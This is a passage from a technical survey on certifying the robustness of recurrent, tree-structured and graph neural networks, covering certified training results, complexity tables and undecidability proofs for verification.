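The tree could also be independent of grammar. Gaudreault and Mao (2026), in *Parallel Recursive LSTM*, merge neighbouring states in a balanced tree whose shape depends only on the number of words. They use it to run recurrent computation in parallel, and test it on formal-language tasks. Substituting a word would not change the tree's shape, so ARC's merge equation should apply directly. Deletion would be harder because it shifts the words that follow. If the tree pairs the first word with the second and the third with the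 fourth, deleting the first word changes every later pair, so the boxes would also have to record how far earlier edits had shifted the words.

Little later work seems to certify tree-structured networks by bounding their states. Lin and Hong test their refinement method only on sequences. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies text classifiers against word edits, but it uses randomised smoothing on the word sequence. Program code would be a natural application because it parses unambiguously into a syntax tree, but *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) also relies on randomised smoothing.

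### Networks over graphs

More theory exists on graph neural networks, which work on any set of nodes and edges. In the most common type, the message-passing network, every node starts with a vector as its label. Each layer updates every node's vector using its old value and the sum of its neighbours' vectors. A node classifier gives an answer for one node, while a graph classifier adds up the final vectors of all nodes and gives one answer for the graph.

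*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no algorithm can verify every graph classifier over graphs of unlimited size. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Each tile in the problem has one word on top and another below, and the task is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same text in both rows. For example, the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb spell "aabbaaabb" in both rows when placed in the order 1, 3, 1, 2.

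Sälzer and Lange represent the two rows as two chains of nodes, one node per letter, with edges between the chains where each tile begins. For any set of tiles, they construct a network that outputs 0 exactly when its input graph encodes a solution. An algorithm that could always determine whether some graph makes a given network output 0 would therefore solve the Post correspondence problem.

Node classifiers are easier to verify when the number of neighbours per node (the degree) is bounded. In a network with $k$ layers, information travels at most $k$ edges, so a node's classification depends only on the part of the graph within that distance. Sälzer and Lange show that a tree of depth $k$ can always replace this part without changing the classification. A bounded degree allows only finitely many tree shapes. For each shape, the algorithm turns the computation into an ordinary feed-forward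 network and runs a complete verifier on it. However, the trees can be large, with up to 3,070 nodes for ten layers and at most three neighbours per node.

Later papers worked out how difficult the decidable cases are. Benedikt, Lu and Tan translated networks into logical formulas to find which of them an algorithm can verify (*Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, 2024). Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues studied networks that compute with a fixed number of bits, as real software does (*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, 2025). Sälzer settled the bounded-degree case and summarised the other results (*Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, 2026).

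The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a network accepts at least one input. Truncated ReLU is ReLU with its output capped at 1. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXPTIME-complete problems are provably harder than those in NP.

| Sums over | Numbers and labels | Activation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Exact numbers, finitely many labels | Truncated ReLU | PSPACE-complete |
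| Neighbours | Exact numbers, finitely many labels | ReLU | Undecidable |
| Neighbours and the whole graph in one layer | Exact numbers, finitely many labels | Truncated ReLU | Undecidable |
| Neighbours, with bounded degree | Exact numbers, any rational labels | Truncated ReLU | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Neighbours | Fixed number of bits | Any | PSPACE-complete |
| Neighbours and the whole graph | Fixed number of bits | Any | NEXPTIME-complete |

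In the last case, the problem becomes NP-complete if the search covers only graphs up to a given size.

Sälzer's proof for bounded degree, whose idea came from the AI model GPT-6 Astra, also uses binary trees. Each node's label encodes the first and last configurations of part of a computer's run, and the node's two children cover the halves of that part. A tree of depth $p$ can describe a run of $2^p$ steps, and a network needs only about $p$ rounds of messages to check it. The labels must allow numbers of unlimited precision, because one number encodes an entire section of the computer's memory.

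None of these results directly covers a Tree-LSTM over trees of every size. A graph network has a fixed number of layers, so it combines information only from a limited distance, while the number of merges in a Tree-LSTM grows with the tree. The reduction to finitely many trees therefore fails. ARC avoids the problem because it certifies only individual inputs.

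## Training networks that can be certified, and the measured results

ARC's bounds are sound for any LSTM, but for most LSTMs they are too wide to prove robustness on many inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM normally on SST2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and allowed up to two deletions and two synonym substitutions per sentence. They tried every permitted edit and found that the network was correct and robust on 68.9% of the test sentences, but ARC certified only 4.6%.

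Normal training does nothing to keep boxes narrow. Suppose one network computes its output as $6x-5x$, using two hidden units, and another computes $x$ directly. Their outputs are always equal, so their normal loss is too. If $x$ can change by up to 0.1, so can both outputs, but the box for the first network allows a change of up to 1.1. Certified training adds a loss term that is larger for the first network.

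### Training on the worst case in the box

Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of training for LSTMs in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. For each training example, they compute the box of possible outputs and take the highest loss $\hat L$ that any output in the box would give. Training then minimises a mixture of this bound and the normal loss $L$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} (1-\kappa)\,L_\theta(x,y) + \kappa\,\hat L_\theta(x,y)$$

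Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and the mixing weight $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a positive review scores 0.6, where any score above zero means "positive", and its box is $[-0.2, 1.4]$. The normal loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.6}) = 0.44$, and the worst-case loss is $\log(1+e^{0.2}) = 0.80$. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the mixture is 0.73. Training can lower it by raising the score or by narrowing the box.

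Large boxes make this difficult at the start, so Jia and colleagues enlarge them gradually. If a word's vector has the value $v$ in some coordinate and its synonyms span the interval $[l,u]$, training uses

$$[\,v-\epsilon(v-l),\; v+\epsilon(u-v)\,]$$

and raises $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. For the LSTM this took 20 epochs (passes through the training data), while $\kappa$ rose from 0 to 0.8.

The paper's tests give mixed support for this schedule. The table shows the share of 1,000 IMDB film reviews that the researchers could certify with and without the gradual increases.

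| Schedule | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ both increase | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Only $\epsilon$ increases | 63.0 | 74.5 |
| Only $\kappa$ increases | 43.7 | 67.6 |
| Both fixed from the start | 62.0 | 65.3 |

Enlarging the boxes gradually helped the convolutional network in both comparisons. For the LSTM it made a large difference only when $\kappa$ also increased.

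The schedule mattered more in the toy task of matching the first and last words. Jia and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on the normal loss alone, 50 with increasing $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$, and 17 with both at their full values. Certified accuracy (the share of test inputs that are both correct and proved robust) reached 100% on sequences of 3 to 10 words, but training got stuck in poor solutions without the first phase.

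An LSTM can use its gates to keep its boxes narrow in this task. If a memory cell's forget gate stays close to 1 and its input gate close to 0, the cell keeps its content whatever the middle words are. The sigmoid is almost flat where its output is near 0 or 1, so uncertainty about the words widens the box only a little.

Certified accuracy also depends on the word vectors. Jia and colleagues put a trainable layer after the standard word vectors and drew the boxes around its output. Without this layer, none of the convolutional networks they trained exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy. Giving all synonyms the same vector would shrink the boxes to points, but it would also erase meaning. Chains of synonyms connect 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so all of these words would share one vector.

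On IMDB, an attacker could replace any number of words with synonyms. A genetic algorithm searched for misclassified versions by repeatedly altering and recombining reviews. True robust accuracy lies between the values in the two columns.

| Training of the LSTM | Correct after the attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| With four randomly altered copies of each review | 33.0 | 0.0 |
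| Certified | 64.7 | 63.0 |

The normally trained LSTM was so fragile here that even a perfect verifier could have certified at most 6.9% of the reviews. Certified training made the LSTM more robust, and the share of reviews that withstood the attack was only 1.7 points higher than the share proved robust using boxes.

### Results with deletions and duplications

ARC training uses the same mixture but takes the worst-case loss from ARC's final box. Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs with 100 hidden units on SST2. They combined the edits in pairs and allowed each edit up to twice. They also measured exhaustive accuracy, the share of test sentences the network classifies correctly under every permitted combination of edits.

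| Network and edits | Training | Plain accuracy | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, deletion and substitution | Normal | 84.6 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| | ARC | 82.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| LSTM, duplication and substitution | Normal | 84.6 | 55.1 | 0.5 |
| | ARC | 80.2 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| LSTM, deletion and duplication | Normal | 84.6 | 65.2 | 1.2 |
| | ARC | 82.6 | 74.6 | 69.4 |
| Bidirectional, deletion and substitution | Normal | 83.0 | 68.0 | 8.2 |
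| | ARC | 83.5 | 77.5 | 70.9 |
| Bidirectional, duplication and substitution | Normal | 83.0 | 56.1 | 2.1 |
| | ARC | 80.2 | 66.4 | 59.8 |
| Bidirectional, deletion and duplication | Normal | 83.0 | 65.5 | 6.4 |
| | ARC | 82.6 | 71.8 | 66.2 |

The difference between plain and exhaustive accuracy is the share of sentences that the network classifies correctly until some permitted edit changes the prediction. The difference between exhaustive and certified accuracy is the share that withstand every permitted edit but that the proof fails to certify. For the normal LSTM with deletion and substitution, these differences are 15.7 and 64.3 points. After ARC training, they are 5.5 and 4.5 points. Most of the gain in certified accuracy therefore comes from tighter boxes, and a smaller part from a more robust network.

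Other kinds of training improve robustness without making it provable. Zhang and colleagues also trained LSTMs on randomly edited sentences and on sentences altered by HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to find harmful edits. Both methods raised exhaustive accuracy for deletion and substitution above 74%, but ARC could certify at most 5.5% of the test set.

The HotFlip experiments also show how much accuracy under attack can overstate robustness. After HotFlip training on duplication and substitution, a bidirectional LSTM withstood the attack on 76.6% of the test sentences, but its exhaustive accuracy was 55.5%, slightly below that of the normally trained network.

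### Larger budgets

Zhang and colleagues tested how certification changes as the perturbation space grows. They used the LSTM trained on up to two duplications and two substitutions, and varied the maximum number of both edits together. With up to five of each allowed, the perturbation spaces reach about $10^{10}$ strings, too many to check exhaustively.

| Budget for each edit | Certified | Exhaustive | Correct under HotFlip |
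|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 61.9 | 68.9 |
| 4 | 45.0 | not measured | 67.9 |
| 5 | 41.7 | not measured | 67.6 |

When the budget rose from one to three, certified accuracy fell by 14.2 points, but exhaustive accuracy fell by 5.4. The other 8.8 points come from ARC's bounds becoming looser as it joins boxes from more versions of the sentence. At a budget of five, exhaustive accuracy must lie between 41.7% and 61.9%. The upper limit holds because the perturbation space contains every string that a budget of three allows. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics processor.

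### Comparisons with other training methods

Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with two training methods designed for substitutions, using bidirectional LSTMs on IMDB. The first, which they call CertSub, is the training method of Jia and colleagues. The second, ASCC, uses gradients to search for the most harmful mixture of synonym vectors and trains on that mixture, but it provides no certificates. Zhang and colleagues used ARC to compute the certified figures for all three networks.

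| Training | Plain accuracy | Certified, 1 substitution | Exhaustive, 1 substitution | Certified, 2 substitutions | Exhaustive, 2 substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertSub | 76.8 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
| ASCC | 82.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.8 |
| ARC | 87.7 and 86.3 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

ARC has two plain accuracies because Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each substitution budget. Training for a specific budget is also ARC's main advantage over CertSub, which trains against any number of substitutions and so prepares the network for a much harder test than this one. ASCC's network is the most robust at two substitutions, even though ARC cannot certify it on any review. It might have done better if Zhang and colleagues had adjusted the word vectors during training, as ASCC normally does, instead of keeping them fixed.

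A3T, the training method for convolutional networks from the same researchers' 2020 paper, uses boxes for some edits and searches for harmful examples of the others. Networks trained with A3T reached an exhaustive accuracy of 70.2% for deletion and substitution and 57.7% for duplication and substitution, about six or seven points below the ARC-trained LSTMs. The networks differ in architecture as well as training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ARC.

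In a more controlled test on LSTMs, Zhang and colleagues combined the two ideas, using boxes only for duplication and trying the substitutions individually. Exhaustive accuracy rose from 64.0% to 66.7% but certified accuracy fell from 55.4% to 15.9%, so the network that is easiest to certify is not always the most robust.

### Boxes against linear bounds

POPQORN's linear bounds preserve correlations that boxes lose, which could make them better for certification. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on the first 100 sentences of SST2, with up to three substitutions.

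| | ARC | POPQORN |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sentence | 0.17 seconds | 12.7 minutes |
| Certified, ARC-trained LSTM | 67% | 22% |
| Certified, normally trained LSTM | 5% | 28% |
| Crashes, ARC-trained LSTM | none reported | 45% |
| Crashes, normally trained LSTM | none reported | 1% |

On the normal network, POPQORN's tighter bounds clearly helped. On the ARC-trained network, the result is hard to interpret because POPQORN crashed on 45 sentences. If it had certified all of them, it would have tied with ARC at 67%.

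POPQORN's task was also harder because it accepts only a ball around each word vector. The researchers chose a radius large enough to include the most distant synonym, so the ball contains many vectors that do not belong to any synonym. It also cannot express a limit of three substitutions. The difference in speed is less ambiguous. Boxes were about 4,500 times faster, which makes them practical inside a training loop that has to compute bounds for every example in every epoch.

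### The price in plain accuracy

ARC training lowered the LSTMs' plain accuracy on SST2 by between 2.0 and 4.4 points. The bidirectional networks lost at most 2.8 points, and one gained half a point.

Accuracy drops more when networks are trained against larger perturbation spaces. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that a bidirectional LSTM reached 89.1% plain accuracy on IMDB after normal training, but 77.6% when trained with boxes against unlimited substitutions. On a dataset of questions from ten topics, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 54.3%.

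Jia and colleagues found that their certified convolutional network classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, while the normal network reached 89% on unseen ones, so overfitting does not explain the certified network's lower accuracy. Making the certified network deeper or wider did not help, but they suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that training methods based on boxes still give the best results on images, even though boxes are comparatively loose bounds. They tuned several such methods across the whole range of trade-offs between plain and certified accuracy. Simple box training did better than earlier papers had reported, especially when it gave the normal loss more weight and more time. At larger perturbations, newer methods had brought little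 progress.

This is also a reason to be cautious about small differences between the text methods. Each row in these tables shows one point on a trade-off, and a different mixing weight could have produced another point.

### Penalties on sensitivity

Bouri and Saoud avoid boxes during training and penalise the network's sensitivity instead. They compute a matrix $M$ whose entries bound the partial derivatives of an LSTM update, and add the sum of these entries to the loss. If input $j$ changes by $\delta_j$, output $i$ of that update changes by at most

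$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

On IMDB, this kept plain accuracy at 89.6% and took 25 seconds per epoch, versus almost five minutes for box training. The paper reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3%, but this is the network's accuracy under one particular attack. The inequality could in principle yield certificates, but the paper's results tables give only plain accuracy and accuracy under attack. As the HotFlip results show, accuracy under attack can overestimate robust accuracy by more than 20 points.

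*S-GBT*, a follow-up by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), also penalises second derivatives and reports improvements of 7.8 to 9.3 points for the same kind of network on IMDB. The figures are again accuracies under attack, but they are calculated only over reviews that the network classified correctly before the attack, whereas Bouri and Saoud's definition has no such restriction. Multiplying by the new network's 88.4% accuracy without an attack gives comparable figures of about 76%, 76% and 82% for the three attacks. The older method's figures are 77%, 78% and 84%, so the reported improvement may come entirely from the change in which reviews are counted.

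### State space models

Some newer recurrent networks suit boxes better than LSTMs do. In Mamba and minGRU, a GRU whose gates depend only on the input, each coordinate of the state follows its own update:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t,\qquad 0 \le a_t < 1$$

No step rotates the state, so the wrapping effect does not occur in the recurrence. Boxes can still be loose because of how the network computes $a_t$ and $u_t$. Xie and Alanwar could not certify anything under synonym substitution for the normally trained models they tested.

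Certified training on short texts, such as 512-word reviews, can lower the worst-case loss of these models by making the state change more slowly, without making them any more robust on long inputs. In minGRU, $u_t$ has the form $(1-a_t)v_t$. Suppose $a_t$ is a constant $a$, $v_t$ can be anything between −1 and 1, and the state starts at 0. After $n$ steps, the state lies within $1-a^n$ of zero. After 512 steps, this bound is 0.994 with $a = 0.99$ but only 0.05 with $a = 0.9999$. In both cases it approaches 1 as the text gets longer.

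In their first experiments, Xie and Alanwar found that certified Mamba and minGRU models lost their certificates when a very long text preceded the review. They then replaced the worst-case loss with a bound that holds for any number of copies of a preceding text, with different synonym substitutions in each copy. They also limited how slowly the state could change. The resulting minGRU models had 83.7% plain accuracy on IMDB and certificates for 72.2% of the reviews, 2.8 points fewer than without the preceding text. These certificates have no length limit, but they cover only repetitions of one given text.

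Mamba was less reliable, keeping 99% of its certificates but falling below 78% plain accuracy in two of three training runs. The models were stable partly because they forgot earlier text. When 4,096 words of neutral text followed the review, neither kind of model retained any detectable information about it.

A simpler approach is to control the recurrence directly. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies a linear classifier with the update $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t$. Let $\lVert A\rVert_\infty$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$. If it is below 1 and each input number may change by $\delta$, the half-width of the state's box never exceeds

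$$\frac{\delta\,\lVert B\rVert_\infty}{1-\lVert A\rVert_\infty}$$

however long the sequence is. A penalty that pushes $\lVert A\rVert_\infty$ below 1 raised the certified share of toxic-comment examples from 41% to 59%.

Thapliyal overstates this condition by calling it the exact threshold for certification. The 45-degree rotation scaled by 0.9 has a largest row sum of 1.27, and its boxes grow without limit even though the true states shrink towards zero. A method that tracks correlations could still certify such a network.

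The paper also reports a two-layer state space model trained with this penalty to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safeguards. The proof does not extend to that model, and a plain logistic regression detected the prompts at least as well.

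## Why no method can decide every case

Even the certificates of Xie and Alanwar that have no length limit cover only restricted sets of texts, such as repetitions of a given text. A stronger guarantee would be that no input of any length leads the network to a forbidden output. The opposite question, whether some input makes the network produce a particular output, is called satisfiability. For recurrent networks that compute with exact numbers, satisfiability is undecidable, which means no algorithm stops with the right answer for every network.

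The difficulty is that an exact number can hold unlimited information. The toy neuron counts its inputs if each is 1. A single neuron can also store a whole text. If the alphabet has nine letters, numbered 1 to 9, the update $h_t = 10h_{t-1} + x_t$ turns the letters 3, 1, 4 into the number 314.

### A network that checks a counter machine

A two-counter machine, or Minsky machine, is a simple computer with a finite set of states and two counters that hold whole numbers and start at 0. In each state it either adds 1 to a counter or checks whether a counter is zero. If the counter is zero, the machine moves to one state, and otherwise it subtracts 1 and moves to another. Two counters are enough to imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide whether such a machine ever reaches its final state and halts.

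Alsmann and Lange turn any such machine into a state space model whose input word is a record of a run. Each symbol of the word names an action and the state that follows it. The model checks whether the record is correct and ends in the final state, rather than running the machine itself.

Take a machine that adds 1 twice and then subtracts 1 until the counter is zero. It starts in state $q_0$ and halts in state $q_f$. The correct record has five symbols:

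| Symbol | Counter after the action | Previous state | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 1, $q_1$ | 1 | $q_0$ | 0 |
| add 1, $q_2$ | 2 | $q_1$ | 0 |
| subtract 1, $q_2$ | 1 | $q_2$ | 0 |
| subtract 1, $q_2$ | 0 | $q_2$ | 0 |
| counter is zero, $q_f$ | 0 | $q_2$ | 0 |

The model has three layers. The first computes the counters with the recurrence $h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t$, where $u_t$ is 1 for an addition, −1 for a subtraction and 0 for a zero test.

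The second layer recovers the previous state, which it needs for checking the transition. Each machine state has its own coordinate $x_t$, which is 1 if the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise. For each coordinate the layer computes

$$r_t = \tfrac14 r_{t-1} + x_t$$

The possible values of $r_t$ fall into four separate ranges:

| Current bit $x_t$ | Previous bit $x_{t-1}$ | Range of $r_t$ |
|---|---|---|
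| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 13/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/4 to 4/3 |

A small feed-forward ReLU network can therefore read the previous bit from $r_t$. It then checks that the machine's rules allow the transition, that no subtraction has made a counter negative, and that every zero test found its counter at 0. It outputs 0 if the step is correct and a positive number if not.

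The third layer adds up these faults. The model accepts the word if the total is 0 and the last state is $q_f$. If the example is missing one subtraction, the counter is still 1 at the zero test, so the total is positive and the model rejects the word.

An accepted word therefore exists exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided satisfiability would also decide halting. The proof needs no input-dependent gates. It works even if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, because a counter can reach at most a million in a million steps, and 20 bits can store that number.

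Alsmann and Lange count Mamba among the models they study, but their construction uses counters that keep their old value in full, which requires a factor of exactly 1 in front of $h_{t-1}$. In Mamba, as Xie and Alanwar describe it, this factor is always below 1. The proof therefore leaves open whether the problem is undecidable for Mamba's own update.

### Plain ReLU networks

The problem remains undecidable even when the hidden values are kept small. Bollig proves this for a network with one recurrent ReLU layer whose hidden values always stay between 0 and 1.

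The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, the tile puzzle behind the result on graph classifiers. The network reads one tile per step, and its hidden state represents the text in each row as a binary fraction $p$. Adding a 0 to the text changes $p$ to $p/2$, and adding a 1 changes it to $p/2 + 1/2$. Starting from 0, the text "11" gives 0.75 and "10" gives 0.25. The code for every letter begins with 1, which ensures that different texts give different fractions. The network then computes

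$$\tfrac12\big(p_{\text{top}} + 1 - p_{\text{bottom}}\big)$$

The output equals ½ exactly when the two rows spell the same text. Deciding whether any input gives exactly ½ would therefore solve the tile puzzle. Bollig extends the result to the more natural question of whether any input gives an output that reaches a given threshold.

Each tile changes the fractions differently, but a plain recurrent layer multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step. Bollig's network therefore has separate hidden units for each tile. At every step, the units for every tile except the current one receive an extra −1. Their inputs would otherwise be at most 1, so the ReLU sets those units to zero.

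A result on language models shows that allowing for small errors does not help either. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) study single-layer ReLU networks that predict the next symbol of a text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the network gives to each symbol and to the text ending. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, they construct a network whose hidden units imitate the machine while the network reads the letter "a" repeatedly. The end of the text becomes likely only some time after the machine halts.

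If the machine never halts, every text has a probability below 0.12. If it halts, some text has a probability of at least 0.25. An algorithm that could estimate the highest probability to within 0.06 would therefore solve the halting problem. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always decide whether two such networks assign the same probabilities to all texts, which someone would want to check after compressing a network.

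They show that if the probabilities of all finite texts sum to 1, an algorithm can decide whether any text has a probability above a threshold $c$. It lists texts until it finds one above $c$ or the probabilities so far add up to more than $1-c$. However, no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the most probable text, so a tool cannot calculate in advance a length at which it can safely stop.

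### A broader theorem for a stronger machine

Rice's theorem rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. In *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) prove a version for what they call RNN machines. Their examples of such properties include robustness, which they define as continuity, meaning that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output.

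This result is weaker than it sounds, because an RNN machine is much more than a recurrent layer. It has an unlimited supply of registers, and its instructions include jumps, a halt command, and adding or subtracting 1, as well as matrix multiplication and ReLU. The proof uses the ordinary register instructions to run arbitrary programs and does not need the neural ones.

The theorem is false for plain recurrent layers. For example, whether a network's output is positive for the one-item sequence "0" is a non-trivial property of what it computes, but for a ReLU layer with rational weights, running the network for one step decides it. The same test does not work for an RNN machine, which might never halt on that input. Proofs that questions about plain layers are undecidable therefore need specific constructions, such as those of Bollig and of Chen and colleagues.

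### Sigmoid, tanh and a linear update

All of these constructions use ReLU. Chen and colleagues expect LSTMs to be just as difficult but do not prove it. Exact verification of an LSTM may be impossible even for a single update.

In the 1950s, Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Isac, Zohar and colleagues prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) that verifying feed-forward networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU is decidable if and only if such an algorithm exists. Bollig still listed Tarski's question as open in April 2026.

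An LSTM update consists of sums, products, sigmoids and tanh, all of which Tarski's language can express. A positive answer would therefore give an exact method for any fixed number of LSTM steps, but a negative answer would not immediately rule one out, because the equivalence also depends on the logarithmic function, which LSTMs don't use. Bounding the output of a feed-forward network with sigmoids is NP-complete if a small error is acceptable, so the open question is about exact answers.

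Even a linear update with no input leads to an open problem. Suppose $h_t = Ah_{t-1}$, and we want to know whether the first coordinate is ever exactly zero. If $A$ is the 45-degree rotation and the start state is $(1,0)$, the coordinate reaches zero after two steps. In general this is the Skolem Problem, which *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) describes as equivalent to asking whether a simple linear program loop ever ends. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) reports that algorithms are known when each value of the coordinate depends on at most the four before it, which covers up to four hidden units. For five or more, the problem was still open in September 2026.

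### Bounded length and finite precision

Satisfiability becomes decidable if the input length or the number of bits per number is limited. Alsmann and Lange determine how hard the limited problem is for two kinds of state space model. A time-invariant model multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step. A diagonal model scales each coordinate separately, by a factor that may depend on the input.

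| Restriction | Time-invariant | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Length limit, in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit, in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant number of bits | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Bit limit, in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Bit limit, in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

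EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory. Complexity theory measures effort against the size of the problem's description, so it matters whether the length limit is written in unary or binary. In unary, a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks to write, so a word of that length is no longer than the description. In binary, the same limit takes ten digits, so the longest permitted word is exponentially longer than the description of the limit.

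When the length limit is written in unary, the problem is in NP because running the model on a proposed word is enough to check it. The problem is NP-hard because a word can list which columns of a matrix to add up, the recurrence can compute their sum, and finding columns that add up to a given target is NP-complete.

With a fixed number of bits, each coordinate can take only finitely many values, so the model has finitely many states. If an accepted word is long enough, the model must be in exactly the same situation at two different positions. Deleting the symbols between them changes nothing afterwards, so the shorter word is accepted too. For a model with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers per layer and $b$ bits per number, Alsmann and Lange show that if the model accepts any word, it accepts one of length at most

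$$2^{2Ldb}$$

A search through these words needs little memory because it can generate them one symbol at a time and keep only the current state and a step counter. The problem is therefore in PSPACE. The PSPACE-hardness results for diagonal models already hold with six bits per number.

The proofs by counter machine fail for finite-precision arithmetic because the counters cannot grow without limit. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a neuron that keeps adding 1 stops increasing at 16,777,216, since the format cannot represent the next whole number.

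However, a finite number of states can still be far too many to search. The LSTMs that Zhang and colleagues certified have 100 hidden units, so with the memory cell their state consists of 200 numbers. At 32 bits each, one state takes up 6,400 bits (800 bytes), so there are $2^{6400}$ possible states, or about $4\times10^{1926}$.

### What this means for verification tools

Without a limit on length or precision, no sound method can be complete. Suppose a sound method could eventually prove every true property of a ReLU network over a finite alphabet. A user could run it alongside a program that tries every word in order of length. If the property were true, the method would eventually prove it, and if it were false, the program would eventually find a word that violates it. Together they would decide every case, which is impossible.

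A sound method that always stops must therefore sometimes return "unknown". It must do so for infinitely many true properties, because a programmer could hard-code the answers for a finite list and the method would then decide every case. The same limit applies to any search for inductive invariants, and Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti's undecidability result extends it to agents acting in an environment.

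None of this makes every individual network difficult. Xie and Alanwar give a formula for the long-run bounds of a coordinate with the update $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t$, where $a_t$ is never negative and stays below some number less than 1. If $a_t$ lies within $a_r$ of $a_c$, and $u_t$ within $u_r$ of $u_c$, the box settles at a centre $c^*$ and a half-width $r^*$:

$$c^* = \frac{u_c}{1-a_c},\qquad r^* = \frac{a_r|c^*| + u_r}{1-(a_c+a_r)}$$

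For $a_t$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $u_t$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the box has centre 2 and half-width 0.75, so it is $[1.25, 2.75]$. Extending it to include the start state 0 gives $[0, 2.75]$. The state stays in this box for sequences of any length, because even the largest values give $0.6\cdot2.75 + 1.1 = 2.75$.

Xie and Alanwar extend this idea to networks with several layers and to every text that can be written with a chosen set of words. They tested it on film reviews, using models they had trained to make such proofs possible. When only one neutral word could appear before the review, repeated any number of times, they proved that the prediction would not change for 85.5% of 200 reviews with Mamba and 75.7% with minGRU. When the added text could draw on 8 or 64 words, they could not prove this for any of the reviews.

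## Inductive invariants that hold at every time step

The box $[0, 2.75]$ in the last example is an inductive invariant, because it contains the start state and no permitted update leads out of it. For a set of states $I$ and a set of permitted inputs $X$, the two conditions are

$$h_0 \in I \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(x,h)\in I \;\text{ for every } h\in I \text{ and } x\in X$$

By induction, the start and preservation conditions keep every state in $I$. The start condition puts $h_0$ in $I$, and if $h_{t-1}$ is in $I$, the preservation condition puts $h_t = F(x_t, h_{t-1})$ in $I$ as well. Neither condition depends on $t$, so a verifier only has to examine one update. If every state in $I$ also leads to a permitted output, this proves that the output is permitted at every time step.

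### One check for every length

Suppose the toy neuron keeps only half of its old state:

$$h_t = \max(0,\; 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t),\qquad h_0 = 0,\qquad -3\le x_t\le 3$$

Carrying bounds forward step by step gives upper bounds of 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625 for the first four steps. After $t$ steps the upper bound is $6(1-2^{-t})$, which keeps rising but never reaches 6, so a verifier that repeats this until the bounds stop changing would never finish.

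The interval $[0,6]$ contains the start state 0. From any state in this interval, the next state is at most $0.5\cdot 6 + 3 = 6$, and ReLU keeps it from being negative. This single check therefore proves that the state stays between 0 and 6 at every time step.

The verifier has to guess this interval, but the guess need not be exact. The interval $[0,10]$ also passes, because 10 leads to at most 8, while $[0,5]$ fails because 5 can lead to 5.5. If the weight on the old state is $w$, with $0\le w<1$, the interval $[0,b]$ passes whenever $b \ge 3/(1-w)$. The smallest $b$ is 6 for a weight of 0.5 and 300 for a weight of 0.99. With a weight of 1, as in the original toy neuron, no method could find a finite interval that passes, because an input of 3 at every step takes the state past any limit.

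### RnnVerify and the snapshot network

Jacoby and colleagues handle such networks by letting the bound grow with time. Their tool, RnnVerify, reduces the problem to questions about a feed-forward network and passes these to an existing verifier, Marabou.

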